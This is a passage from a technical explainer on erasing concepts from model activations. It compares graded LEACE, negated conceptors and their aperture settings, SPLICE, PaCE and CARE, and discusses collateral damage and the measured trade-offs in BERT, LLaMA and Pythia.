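Graded mean projection maps the activation to ((1 − g)x₁, x₂), while graded LEACE maps it to ((1 − g)x₁ + gx₂/4, x₂). Both leave a class gap of 2(1 − g), but the mean squared edit is 2g² for mean projection and 1.75g² for LEACE, so LEACE's is one eighth smaller at every strength. At g = ½, where both methods leave the same class gap as the conceptor for the class means, the mean squared edit is 0.5 for mean projection and 0.44 for LEACE.

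Graded LEACE differs much more from the conceptor for all the data. To lower the class gap to 0.71, graded LEACE needs g = 9/14 and a mean squared edit of 0.72. The conceptor's edit is 3.53, almost five times as large. Graded LEACE also leaves x₂ unchanged. However, LEACE has an advantage in this comparison because it uses gender labels and the conceptor does not.

LEACE's guarantee no longer holds when the removal is graded, however. Graded LEACE multiplies the best probe's score, 4x₁ − x₂, by 1 − g. For any g below 1, the score keeps its sign, so a frozen copy of that probe with its threshold at zero makes the same predictions as before. With graded mean projection at g = ½, the frozen probe's accuracy falls to 84.1% because halving x₁ changes the balance between the two entries. Retraining restores it to 87.6%. At g = 0.99, graded LEACE reduces the class gap to 0.02, and a retrained probe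 needs weights 100 times as large to recover the original scores. Its accuracy is still 87.6%, and it drops to 50% only when g reaches 1.

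## Choosing the aperture

The aperture α sets how much variance a direction must have for a conceptor to include it in the concept. The threshold is the eigenvalue λ = 1/α², at which the negated conceptor keeps half of the component along that direction. A larger aperture lowers the threshold, so the edit removes more.

### The two limits

As α approaches 0, λ grows without bound and every gain falls to 0, so the negated conceptor leaves activations unchanged. As α approaches infinity, the negated conceptor deletes the whole span of the fitting data. Liu and colleagues note that this would set all their word vectors to zero, since a large vocabulary varies in every dimension.

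Jaeger proves that the conceptor becomes a hard projection as the aperture α approaches zero or infinity, so the edit is graded only in between. For any one direction, the gain rises from 10% to 90% as α grows ninefold, which is a fairly narrow range.

### Why the same aperture can mean different things

The effect of an aperture depends on the scale of the activations. Jaeger shows that using aperture α has the same effect as multiplying all the activations used for fitting by α and using an aperture of 1. The name comes from photography, where the light reaching the film grows with the square of the lens opening's diameter.

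Suppose the concept's main direction has an eigenvalue of 4 and we want a gain of 0.9. This requires λ = 4/9, or α = 1.5. If another layer represents the same information with activations ten times as large, the eigenvalue is 400 and the same aperture gives a gain of 0.999. The negated conceptor then keeps 0.1% of the component instead of 10%. Lowering α to 0.15 restores the original gain.

Other choices also change the scale of the eigenvalues, including whether the activations are centred. Summing over n examples instead of averaging multiplies every eigenvalue by n, which has the same effect as multiplying the aperture by √n. An aperture is therefore hard to interpret unless a paper also reports the eigenvalues or the gains.

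Papers also use "aperture" for different quantities. *Conceptor-Aided Debiasing of Large Language Models* calls α⁻² the aperture, which is λ here. With "an aperture of 0.1", a direction with eigenvalue 1 has a gain of 0.01 if the term means α and 0.91 if it means α⁻².

### Jaeger's criteria

Jaeger proposed two ways to choose an aperture automatically. One of them, the attenuation criterion, selects the aperture at which the conceptor suppresses the smallest share of a recurrent network's signal. It requires running the network with the conceptor in its feedback loop.

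The norm-gradient criterion uses only the conceptor. It selects the aperture α at which ‖C‖², the sum of the squared gains, grows fastest with respect to log α. For a single direction with gain g, this growth rate is 4g²(1 − g), which is highest at g = 2/3. The criterion therefore tends to give as many directions as possible a gain near 2/3.

This criterion can be a poor choice for removal. Suppose a concept has 5 directions with an eigenvalue of 100, and the fitting data also vary along 500 other directions with an eigenvalue of 1. The 500 directions dominate the sum, so the criterion selects a λ of about 0.5. The negated conceptor then removes 99.5% of the concept, but also two thirds of the component along each of the other 500.

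Jaeger wanted to keep a pattern rather than remove one, and apertures chosen by either criterion usually replayed the stored signals well. He calls the criteria "purely heuristic" and says that some of the dozens of alternatives he tried worked equally well. The right aperture depends on the task, which for removal includes limiting the damage.

### Setting the strength relative to the data

A researcher can avoid the problem of scale by choosing a target quota (the average gain over all dimensions) and solving for λ. The quota always rises with α, so a simple search finds the value that meets the target. For the cloud with variances of 9 and 1, a quota of 0.5 requires λ = 3, which gives gains of 0.75 and 0.25. If the activations become ten times as large, λ rises to 300 and the gains stay the same.

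The conceptor's trace, which is the sum of its gains, equals the quota times the number of dimensions. For a hard projection, the trace is the number of directions that its complement deletes. A trace of 10 can come from ten directions with a gain of 1 or a hundred with a gain of 0.1, so the quota fixes the total shrinkage but not how it is spread across directions.

The trace also cannot exceed the number of fitting examples. With 200 sentences and 2,304 dimensions, the highest possible quota is 0.087, so no aperture gives a quota of 0.1.

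Another option is to tie λ to the average variance, which is the trace of R divided by the number of dimensions d:

λ = τ · tr(R)/d.

A direction of average variance then has a gain of 1/(1 + τ), which is one half at τ = 1. This rule also adjusts to the scale of each layer.

*The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* tested three values of τ in the middle layers of several models. The table shows how much of the difference between the two poles remains after applying the negated conceptor, measured on held-out text as before.

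| Concept and model | τ = 0.1 | τ = 1 | τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, Gemma 2 2B | 5.4% | 9.8% | 24.6% |
| Political stance, Gemma 2 2B | 11.4% | 17.7% | 33.1% |
| Sentiment, Qwen 2.5 3B | 1.4% | 3.9% | 7.3% |
| Depression, OLMo 3 7B | 47.9% | 48.0% | 51.0% |

In OLMo, lowering λ a hundredfold hardly changed how much of the depression difference survived. Each conceptor was fitted on 182 sentences, which can span at most 182 of the model's 4,096 dimensions. Most of the surviving difference probably lies outside that span, where the conceptor's gain is zero at every aperture. If so, removing more of it would require more varied fitting sentences rather than a larger aperture.

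Small datasets also distort the average. With fewer examples than dimensions, many eigenvalues are zero, making tr(R)/d much lower than the variance of the directions the data cover. If 200 uncentred sentences vary equally along 200 of 2,304 dimensions, τ = 1 gives each of those directions a gain of 0.92 instead of 0.5.

### Sweeping the aperture on held-out data

None of these rules measures whether the edit works. To find out, a researcher has to try a range of apertures, measure removal and damage at each on data not used for fitting, and plot the two against each other.

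Suppose a concept lies along a direction with eigenvalue 9, and something worth keeping lies along a direction with eigenvalue 1.

| α | λ | Concept kept | Other information kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 92% | 99% |
| 0.33 | 9 | 50% | 90% |
| 0.58 | 3 | 25% | 75% |
| 1 | 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.11 | 1.2% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.1% | 1% |

The difference between the last two columns is greatest at λ = 3, the geometric mean of the two eigenvalues. In general, for eigenvalues r and q with r larger, the best λ by this measure is √(rq), and the largest possible difference is

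(√r − √q)/(√r + √q).

This is 50 percentage points for 9 and 1, but only 17 for the earlier pair of 4 and 2. A developer who cares more about removal than about damage would choose a larger aperture than this formula suggests, and the plot shows how much more damage this would do.

Apertures in a sweep should increase by a constant factor, because the gains depend on ratios. Doubling the aperture at each step puts about three points in the range where a given direction's gain rises from 10% to 90%.

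The aperture sweep should measure removal with a frozen readout or from the text the model generates, because a retrained probe's accuracy may not change with the aperture.

The data used to choose the aperture should not also provide the final score. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tried nine apertures from 0.001 to 10, along with several other settings, to find conceptors that made a model express a concept more strongly. They measured how often steered text scored higher on the concept than unsteered text. For political leaning in Gemma 2 2B, steered text scored higher on 74% of the 50 prompts used in the search when they applied the best setting, but text steered with conceptors scored higher on only 53% of 500 prompts in a larger test.

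Chance could explain much of that drop. The full grid had about a thousand combinations per layer. If none of them had any effect and each were tested independently on 50 prompts, the best would typically win on about 72%. The real combinations were related to one another, so the bias was probably smaller, but a fair final score still requires a third set of data.

### Changing the aperture of a fitted conceptor

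A sweep does not require fitting a new conceptor each time. Jaeger gives a formula that multiplies the aperture of an existing conceptor C by a factor γ:

φ(C, γ) = C(C + γ⁻²(I − C))⁻¹.

The formula does not need the original activations or the original aperture. Scaling the aperture by γ leaves the eigenvectors unchanged and multiplies the odds of each gain, g/(1 − g), by γ², because the odds equal r/λ, or α²r. For example, tripling the aperture raises a gain of 0.5 to 0.9, because the odds increase from 1 to 9.

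The formula leaves gains of exactly 0 or 1 unchanged, so it has no effect on a hard projection. For the same reason, if rounding has turned a gain of 0.99999 into 1, lowering the aperture can no longer reduce it.

Multiplying the aperture of C by γ divides the aperture of the negated matrix, I − C, by γ. Someone who has stored only I − C therefore needs a γ below 1 in the formula to strengthen removal.

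### Apertures in published work

Published apertures vary widely. Jaeger judged by eye that apertures between 630 and 1,000 worked best in a network of 500 neurons that stored four chaotic signals. Liu and colleagues used 2 for word vectors, and Razdan and Balamurugan used 0.05 in language models.

In May 2026, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues used α = 10 to analyse the geometry of sentiment, political leaning and depression. With 200 sentences per conceptor, the highest possible trace was 200. Averaged over layers, the traces ranged from 196.4 to 198.3 in the two Gemma models and from 188.7 to 193.8 in Qwen.

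These conceptors were therefore close to hard projections onto the span of the 200 sentences, with an average gain between 0.94 and 0.99 within that span. Negating them would delete nearly every difference between the sentences, including differences in topic and wording. Their traces were so close to the limit that they mostly reflected the number of sentences.

The paper interprets the small remaining differences as a sign of how complex each concept is, since sentiment had the lowest trace and depression the highest in all three models. But in Gemma 2 2B, those two traces differed by only 1.4 out of 200.

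Under the odds rule, lowering the aperture from 10 to 1 would reduce a gain of 0.98 to 0.33. The highest gain in Razdan and Balamurugan's study was 0.17, and an aperture of 10 would have raised it to 0.9999. Both papers call their edits conceptors, but Razdan and Balamurugan's setting makes a mild adjustment, while the other paper's is nearly a hard projection.

The aperture in *Conceptor-Aided Debiasing of Large Language Models* is less certain. The paper keeps α at its default of 1 and says that a grid search did not help with debiasing. Its equation for the conceptor divides XXᵀ by n, where the columns of X are the n fitting activations, but its printed algorithm leaves out the division:

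C = XXᵀ(XXᵀ + I)⁻¹.

Since XXᵀ equals nR, where n is the number of activations, this is a conceptor with aperture α = √n. With 10,000 activations, the aperture would be 100 instead of 1. Anyone reproducing the work should check which version the released code uses.

If the code follows the algorithm, that could also explain why the grid search didn't help. Once the aperture is very large, changing it does little more than rescale the edited vectors, as described earlier. The paper's main bias test uses cosine similarity, which depends only on the angles between vectors, so its score would barely change. If the code follows the equation, the failure of the grid search needs another explanation.

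### Adding a separate strength setting

A conceptor can also have a strength β, as in *MidSteer*. For removal, the edited activation is x − βCx, which keeps a fraction 1 − βg of the component along a direction with gain g. Changing β scales all the gains by the same factor, while changing the aperture changes their ratios.

In the example with eigenvalues of 9 and 1, setting λ = 1 and β = 0.5 keeps 55% of the concept and 75% of the other information. A smaller aperture at full strength, with λ = 11 and β = 1, also keeps 55% of the concept but 92% of the other information. Lowering the aperture is therefore the better way to make this edit milder.

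A small aperture can be combined with a strength above 1. With λ = 100 and β = 10.9, the edit removes 90% of the concept and 11% of the other information. With λ = 1 and β = 1, it removes the same share of the concept but 50% of the other information. The combination is safe only if the concept's directions have the largest eigenvalues, because any direction with a larger eigenvalue loses more than the concept does. For example, at λ = 100 and β = 10.9, the edit multiplies the component along a direction with an eigenvalue of 18 by −0.66, reversing its sign.

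Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tested two ways to apply a strength β to a conceptor C that keeps a concept. Replacement changes the activation x to βCx, while interpolation changes it to (1 − β)x + βCx. When the aperture α is small, C is close to α²R, so replacement depends almost entirely on the product βα². Doubling β then has nearly the same effect as raising α by 41%, so a grid search over α and β repeats many nearly identical tests.

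Interpolation keeps at least 1 − β of every direction, however small the aperture. Replacement has no such minimum and can reduce most of the activation to almost nothing. This may be why 38% of replacement settings produced degenerate text, compared with 13% of interpolation settings. Text was counted as degenerate when answers averaged more than twice their usual length. For sentiment, replacement also had a higher median success rate than interpolation, 52% compared with 40%.

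### Editing several layers

A negated conceptor, unlike a hard projection, shrinks the activation again each time we apply it. The residual stream carries an edited activation into later layers, so edits at several layers compound.

Suppose the conceptors at 12 layers have the same eigenvectors and gains, and the layers add nothing along a given direction. Keeping 90% of that direction at each layer leaves 28% after all 12, and keeping 50% leaves 0.02%. To leave 10% overall, each edit should keep about 83%, which requires an aperture 6.5 times smaller than a single edit would need to leave 10%. Real layers add new contributions, so the actual loss may be smaller.

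Compounding also makes the edit more selective. With 12 identical edits, the fraction kept falls from 90% to 10% over a 24-fold increase in the eigenvalue, compared with an 81-fold increase for a single edit. Spreading mild edits over several layers could therefore separate the concept from other information better than one strong edit, if the layers represent both along similar directions.

The result also depends on when we fit the conceptors. If we fit them all on the unedited model, each one's gains are based on the concept's full variance, even though earlier edits have reduced it. If we fit them in order, each on activations that have passed through the earlier edits, the later gains are lower. After one edit, the variance in any direction of the fitting data is at most λ/4, by the earlier formula for the remaining variance. If the next layer added nothing to the activations, a second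 conceptor with the same λ would have gains of at most 0.2.

*Conceptor-Aided Debiasing of Large Language Models* placed a negated conceptor after every layer of BERT. Without further training, this multi-layer edit reduced measured bias more than a single-layer edit in the smallest version of BERT, but less at most layers of the standard version. The paper suggests that the edits overlap, because the bias in each layer partly comes from the layers before it. It did not test a smaller aperture for the multi-layer edit, so the results don't show whether excessive shrinkage contributed to the weaker result in the standard version.

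### Can the quota identify good layers?

Researchers usually choose a layer by training a probe at each one, which requires labels. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues suggested using the quota instead, since it comes directly from the conceptor. They compared the quota at each layer with the AUC of a probe for the concept there. AUC is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, and chance is 0.5.

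With α = 10, the correlation across layers was between 0.71 and 0.96 in 16 of 18 comparisons. The two exceptions, at 0.15 and 0.07, involved a depression dataset on which the probes did only slightly better than chance at every layer, so there was little variation to predict. The results were similar for apertures between 2 and 50.

A follow-up led by the same first author, *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces*, found weaker support for using quota to choose a layer. The correlation was positive in all 30 combinations of five models and six datasets, and averaged 0.789. Yet choosing the layer with the highest quota gave an AUC 1.7 percentage points lower, on average, than choosing the middle layer.

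The scale of the activations helps explain the gap between these results. With a fixed aperture, doubling all the activations at a layer raises the quota but adds no information about the concept. In the two-dimensional cloud with λ = 3, doubling raises the quota from 0.5 to 0.75. Activation size and probe performance can both change with depth, so the quota may follow probe performance without measuring anything about the concept.

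The follow-up tested this by adjusting for depth and total variance, and the average correlation fell to 0.216, though the correlation remained close to 0.5 in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Two other summaries of the eigenvalues, which ignore scale, had average correlations with probe performance of about −0.46 and −0.45 before any adjustment.

Even an accurate guide to probe performance may not identify the best layer to edit, because a model may not use a concept where a probe reads it most easily. In the May study's steering experiments on Gemma 2 2B, conceptors had their largest advantage over adding a vector in layers 3 to 10 for sentiment and layers 15 to 24 for political leaning. The quota was also high in those layers, but the experiments amplified concepts instead of removing them. A developer choosing a layer for removal therefore still has to sweep over layers, with a separate λ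 to suit each layer's scale.

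## Why removing one concept damages others

Concepts share an activation's dimensions, so editing one concept usually changes others. This happens when the model represents two concepts along overlapping directions, or when the concepts tend to occur together in the data used to fit the edit, even if their directions are perpendicular.

### Overlapping subspaces

Suppose one concept varies along (1, 0) and another along (0.6, 0.8). Deleting the first direction turns (0.6, 0.8) into (0, 0.8), which has 64% of the original squared length. The missing 36% is the square of the dot product of the two directions.

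*The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* extends this to larger subspaces. Write k perpendicular unit vectors that span concept A's subspace as the columns of a matrix U_A, and do the same for concept B. Then

overlap = ‖U_AᵀU_B‖²/k,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The overlap is 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if they are identical.

Each column of U_B has a part inside A's subspace and a part perpendicular to it. Hard removal of A deletes the first part and keeps the second. The squared lengths of the two parts add up to 1. The overlap is the average squared length of the deleted part, so B keeps a 1 − overlap share of its squared length.

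The paper measured this for the 20 strongest conceptor directions of three concepts, averaged over all layers of each model:

| Model | Sentiment and depression | Sentiment and politics | Depression and politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.321 | 0.154 | 0.163 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.300 | 0.134 | 0.143 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.332 | 0.169 | 0.182 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.318 | 0.096 | 0.108 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.221 | 0.035 | 0.042 |

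Deleting the sentiment directions leaves between 66.8% and 77.9% of the squared length of the directions for expressions of depression, and deleting the depression directions leaves the same share of the sentiment directions. Deleting the political directions leaves between 81.8% and 96.5% of the sentiment or depression directions. Sentiment and depression had the largest overlap in all 168 layers, which makes sense because sentences about depression are usually negative.

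Two random 20-dimensional subspaces have an average overlap of 20/d in d dimensions, or 0.005 to 0.010 in these models. The smallest overlap in the table is about seven times that. Some of the excess probably has little to do with the concepts, because a conceptor's strongest directions also reflect topic and wording. Twenty directions fitted to neutral sentences about the same topics still captured 6% to 19% of the squared length of the difference between positive and negative sentences.

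Deletion can also cause different kinds of damage at the same overlap. Two planes have an overlap of 0.5 if they share one direction and are otherwise perpendicular. Deleting one plane then removes the shared direction from the other and leaves its second direction untouched. Two planes in four dimensions also have an overlap of 0.5 if every direction in one is at 45 degrees to the other. Deleting one then shrinks both directions of the other to 71% of their length, and a retrained readout could recover both if nothing else varied along what remains.

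### What softening saves

Now suppose a graded edit applies the same gain g to all of A's directions. It multiplies the part of B inside A's subspace by 1 − g, so with an overlap of s, the share of B's squared length that survives is

1 − s + s(1 − g)².

The table uses the overlap between sentiment and depression in Llama, which is 0.318. It also shows how much signal reaches a frozen readout that reads along a concept's own directions. This is 1 − g for the target concept and, on average, 1 − gs for the other concept.

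| Gain g | Target, squared length kept | Other concept, squared length kept | Target, frozen readout | Other concept, frozen readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (hard) | 0% | 68% | 0% | 68% |
| 0.8 | 4% | 69% | 20% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 76% | 50% | 84% |
| 0.2 | 64% | 89% | 80% | 94% |

Mild softening does little to protect the other concept. By either measure, the other concept's loss is always s times the target's loss, so it loses 3.2 points for every 10 removed from the target. Changing g changes the size of both losses but not their ratio.

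Only unequal gains can change that ratio. Suppose the target has two directions, and the other concept has one of these plus an unrelated direction, for an overlap of 0.5. With gains of 0.2 on the shared direction and 0.9 on the target's other direction, the other concept loses 18% of its squared length. Swapping the gains raises this to 49.5%, although the target loses 67.5% either way. A conceptor has unequal gains, but they depend on how much its fitting data vary in each direction, so it protects the other concept only if the data happen to vary less in the shared directions.

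### When the concept predicts the task

Removing one concept can damage another even when their directions are perpendicular, if the concepts are correlated in the data. Suppose an activation has one entry for gender, g, which is 1 for men and −1 for women, and one for profession, p, which is 1 for surgeons and −1 for nurses. Half the people are men, 90% of the men are surgeons, and 90% of the women are nurses. The correlation between g and p is then 0.8.

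The activation's covariance with gender is (1, 0.8), and its covariance with profession is (0.8, 1). Linear guardedness requires deleting the first of these directions, which is almost the same as the second. LEACE, which makes the smallest edit that does this, produces

(0, p − 0.8g).

The profession entry falls from 1 to 0.2 for male surgeons and rises from 1 to 1.8 for female surgeons. In real activations, noise could easily prevent a frozen readout from detecting a value of 0.2. The squared length of the covariance with profession falls to 8% of its original value.

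Holstege and colleagues measured this loss in BERT. They trained it to recognise biographies of professors, using data in which 90% of the men and 10% of the women were professors, and then removed gender from its activations. LEACE kept 7% of the squared covariance with the professor label, close to the figure in the example, while mean projection kept 0.1%.

### Preserving the covariance with the task

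As described earlier, their own method, SPLICE, erases the concept while keeping the activation's covariance with the task the same. It computes the smallest edit that meets both conditions in three steps:

1. Whiten the centred activations, as in LEACE.
2. Project them along the whitened covariance with the concept, onto a space that contains the whitened covariance with the task and every direction perpendicular to both.
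3. Undo the whitening and add the mean back.

In matrix form, the edit of the centred activations is

P = W⁺V(UᵀV)⁻¹UᵀW.

Here W is the whitening matrix and W⁺ is its pseudoinverse. The columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span all directions perpendicular to the whitened concept covariance. The columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors that span the space where the activations land. If the two covariances are perpendicular after whitening, SPLICE is identical to LEACE. If they point in the same direction, no edit can meet both conditions.

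In the example with surgeons and nurses, SPLICE gives

(0.8, 1) × (p − 0.8g)/0.36.

The profession entry is now 0.56 for male surgeons and 5 for female surgeons. Its covariance with profession returns to 1, but only because the edit exaggerates the entries of the minority who do not fit the pattern. The mean squared edit is 4.56, compared with 1.64 for LEACE.

The same exaggeration is visible in photographs. Holstege and colleagues removed smiling from the pixels of portraits while preserving glasses, using data in which most people who smiled wore glasses and most who did not smile wore none. Among the people who did not fit this pattern, SPLICE darkened the glasses of those who wore them without smiling and lightened the area around the eyes of those who smiled without glasses.

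SPLICE helped most when the concept and the task were strongly correlated. In the professor experiment, the researchers varied the correlation in the training data and tested on data with none. After each edit, they retrained the last layer with regularization. The stronger the correlation, the more SPLICE outperformed LEACE and mean projection, both in overall accuracy and in accuracy on whichever combination of gender and profession was classified least accurately. They found the same pattern when they removed the concept of language from a classifier of toxic comments in English, German and French.

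The advantage disappeared as they weakened the regularization, which their theorem about retrained classifiers predicts. It also disappeared on the full set of 28 professions, where gender and profession are less strongly related and all three methods reached about 81.5% profession accuracy after retraining. With the last layer frozen, accuracy fell from 81.3% before the edit to 81.1% with LEACE and SPLICE, and to 78.4% with mean projection.

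Editing several layers was less reliable. In one test, Llama models had to say which of two people in a sentence a pronoun referred to, regardless of stereotypes about their professions. SPLICE gave the best accuracy in two of three models when it edited only the last layer. In Llama 2 7B, accuracy with SPLICE fell as the researchers edited more layers, perhaps because SPLICE had to preserve covariances with 40 professions at once.

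In the separate test of "he" and "she" described earlier, the last nine layers of the same model were edited. The factor for factual gender rose from 15.71 to 78.17 with SPLICE and to 26.12 with LEACE. Preserving a covariance at every layer thus changed the model's behaviour a great deal.

### When LEACE deletes everything

LEACE removes one dimension to erase gender, but it can remove many more when the concept is itself a vector. In the earlier example from *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views*, the activation had four independent entries, and the concept was a second vector with four entries. The correlations between matching entries were 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3. LEACE had to set every activation to zero, even though the concept explained only 9% of the variance in each of the last two entries.

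Sampling error makes this worse, because two unrelated vectors almost never have a covariance of exactly zero in a finite dataset. If the concept vector has at least as many entries as the activation, exact LEACE would therefore usually delete everything in the activation, even when the two are unrelated.

One alternative is to subtract a prediction based on the concept's true value, as the oracle version of LEACE does. This keeps 91% of the information in each of the last two entries, but it also keeps 51% of the second entry, which the researchers wanted to remove.

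The paper's method instead finds pairs of directions, one in each vector, whose values are as strongly correlated as possible. It then deletes only the activation directions whose correlation reaches a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.4, it deletes the first two entries and keeps the last two. This gives up linear guardedness, because a linear probe can still use the remaining weak correlations.

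### How much any edit must lose

These losses come from particular linear methods. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) asks how much information even the best possible edit must lose, whether or not it is linear. Call the original activation X, the edited one Z and the concept A. The paper makes five assumptions:

- The edit uses only X, so once X is known, Z gives no further information about A.
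- X and Z each have a finite number of possible values.
- A also has a finite number of possible values.
- No value of X occurs with two different values of A, so X always determines A.
- X has more possible values than A.

The entropy H(X) is the average number of bits needed to specify X, and H(X|A) is the number still needed by someone who already knows A. The mutual information I(Z;X) is the number of bits that Z reveals about X. Perfect erasure means I(Z;A) = 0. The paper shows that in this case

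I(Z;X) ≤ H(X|A),

with equality when Z and A together determine X. Since X determines A, H(X|A) equals H(X) − H(A). Perfect erasure therefore costs at least H(A) bits, which is one bit for a gender label split evenly between two groups.

For example, suppose there are four equally likely activations, two for women and two for men. H(X) is 2 bits and H(X|A) is 1 bit. An edit can merge each of the women's activations with a different one of the men's, leaving two possible outputs. The output then reveals nothing about gender but keeps 1 bit of information about the original activation, which is the most that perfect erasure allows.

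For partial erasure, let ε(u) be the smallest possible I(Z;A) among edits that keep at least u bits about X. For any u between 0 and H(X),

max{0, u − H(X|A)} ≤ ε(u) ≤ u · I(A;X)/H(X).

Once an edit keeps more than H(X|A) bits, every additional bit must reveal at least one more bit about the concept. An edit that keeps u bits can always achieve the upper bound by passing on the whole activation with probability u/H(X) and a blank otherwise. The inequality shows only that the minimum leakage is no higher than this bound, although the paper's discussion treats the bound as the minimum itself.

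With the four activations, an edit that keeps 1.5 bits must reveal between 0.5 and 0.75 bits about gender. It can achieve 0.5 by merging activations with probability one half and leaving them unchanged otherwise. At u = H(X), both bounds equal I(A;X), so an edit that loses no information about the activation also loses none about the concept. A negated conceptor is such an edit because it is invertible.

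These limits depend only on the amount of information, regardless of its meaning. If all activations are equally likely, merging "king" with "receptionist" satisfies the bound as well as merging "king" with "queen", though a frozen language model could make little use of the result of the first merge. The bound for perfect erasure is also not always achievable. The paper's method reaches it when the groups' distributions have the same set of probabilities, even if those probabilities belong to different activations in each group.

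### Telling the edit what to protect

The formula for overlap assumes an orthogonal projection, which deletes everything along the target direction, including what other concepts contribute to it. *PaCE* (Luo, Ding and colleagues, 2024) tries to estimate each concept's contribution before removing the target concept. Suppose "red" is the direction (1, 0) and "apple" is (0.6, 0.8), so their sum, "red apple", is (1.6, 0.8). Orthogonal projection removes red and leaves (0, 0.8), which is no longer the vector for apple. Splitting the activation into red and apple, then removing only the red part, leaves the original apple vector, (0.6, 0.8).

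To do this in a language model, Luo and colleagues built a dictionary of 40,000 concept directions per layer, based on more than 1.2 million sentences. GPT-4 sorted the concepts into harmless ones and ones to remove for a given task. For each activation x, the method looks for coefficients c that minimise

½‖x − Dc‖² + penalty(c),

where the columns of D are the dictionary's directions and the penalty favours using few of them. The method then sets the unwanted concepts' coefficients to zero, adds up the remaining contributions and puts back whatever the dictionary did not explain.

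The penalty is necessary because the dictionary has more directions than the activation space has dimensions, so each activation has infinitely many decompositions. The penalty also shrinks the coefficients, which leaves some of the unwanted concept in the unexplained part that the method adds back. The method protects only concepts in the dictionary. If the dictionary contained only "red" and there were no penalty, the method would be an orthogonal projection again.

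Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, use a much shorter list of concepts to protect, and a graded form of protection. Their method, CARE, removes concepts such as cartoon characters from the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4. It edits the vectors through which the words of a prompt influence the image. An earlier method, AdaVD, subtracts the component along the target's vector t. CARE replaces t with

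d = (R + γI)⁻¹t,

where R is the second-moment matrix of the vectors for the concepts to protect, and γ is a positive number. Apart from its length, d is what remains of t after applying the negated conceptor for the protected concepts, with γ in the role of λ. CARE then subtracts the component along d, using the same gate as AdaVD to limit the edit to vectors that resemble the target.

Suppose the protected concepts vary only along (1, 0), with an eigenvalue of 9, and the target is t = (0.8, 0.6). Deleting t would remove 64% of the squared length of (1, 0). With γ = 1, d is (0.08, 0.6), and deleting that direction removes only 2%. But it also removes only 49% of the target's squared length, and that share falls towards 36% as γ approaches zero. Increasing γ removes more of the target but also more of the protected concepts.

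With γ = 0.5, CARE removed Snoopy more thoroughly than AdaVD and changed images of the five other tested concepts less. The CLIP score, which measures how well the images match the word "Snoopy", fell from 28.51 without an edit to 20.28 with AdaVD and 19.42 with CARE. For Mickey Mouse, the change in the images, measured by FID (a distance between two sets of images), was 5.72 with AdaVD and 4.43 with CARE.

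Removing Snoopy and Mickey together was harder. CARE still did less damage than AdaVD to the four remaining concepts, but it removed Mickey less completely. Mickey's CLIP score fell from 26.57 to 22.55 with CARE and to 19.93 with AdaVD. This may be because Mickey shares more directions with the protected concepts, which would leave CARE less to remove.

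## Measured trade-offs in language models

### Part of speech in BERT

Elazar and colleagues used INLP to test whether BERT relies on part of speech when it predicts words. *LEACE* repeats the test with a much smaller edit. The LEACE method deleted 17 of BERT's 768 dimensions, while 20 rounds of INLP deleted 360. The researchers tagged the words of English sentences with 18 labels, such as noun and verb. They then erased the labels from the activations at one layer, ran the remaining layers as usual and measured how well BERT predicted words.

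LEACE reduced accuracy most when applied at layer 11 and had only a mild effect at any layer before the eighth, while INLP had its largest effect at layer 6. The LEACE result is easier to interpret, because INLP deletes hundreds of dimensions, which can harm predictions regardless of what those dimensions contain. The random control in this experiment deleted only 18 dimensions, so it cannot show how much of INLP's effect came from the size of the edit.

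Linear probes predicted part of speech most accurately in layers earlier than the one where removing it with LEACE did the most harm to BERT. Probe accuracy would therefore have been a poor guide to where BERT uses part of speech.

### Concept scrubbing

Concept scrubbing, which *LEACE* introduced in 2023, erases the concept at every layer in turn, so that later layers cannot rebuild it from what a single edit missed:

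1. Collect the activations that enter the first layer and fit LEACE to them.
2. Apply the edit and run the layer on the edited activations.
3. Fit a new edit to the activations that come out, and continue to the last layer.

Each edit changes what the later layers receive, so later edits fitted on the unedited model could miss part of the concept. Fitting the edits in sequence accounts for these changes, but it is more complicated and needs more storage or computation. Saving all the activations between steps took up to 500 GB, while recomputing them makes the computation grow with the square of the number of layers. According to the paper, INLP cannot replace LEACE here because applying it at several layers does so much collateral damage that the model's output becomes gibberish.

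The researchers removed part-of-speech information from three sizes of Meta's LLaMA and four sizes of Pythia, a family of research models from EleutherAI. They used about four million automatically tagged tokens to fit the edits and another four million to test them. They compared LEACE with SAL (spectral attribute removal), which deletes the same kind of directions but with an orthogonal projection, and with a control that deleted the same number of random directions.

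The table shows the loss in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using a model's predictions. Lower is better. The last column shows the loss of a model that predicts tokens only from how common each one is.

| Model | Unedited | Random deletion | LEACE | SAL | Token frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
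| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

LEACE and SAL both remove the linear information about part of speech, so the 1.51-bit difference between them in LLaMA 7B is mostly collateral damage. The researchers point out that with SAL alone they would have overestimated how much the models rely on part of speech.

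LEACE may also lead to an overestimate. In three of the four Pythia models, it left predictions worse than token frequencies alone would give. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should still retain information about which words are common, so the edits must have damaged something else. The random control does not rule this out, because 17 random directions in LLaMA 7B's 4,096-dimensional activation space contain about 0.4% of the variance on average, while the directions that separate nouns from verbs probably contain much more.

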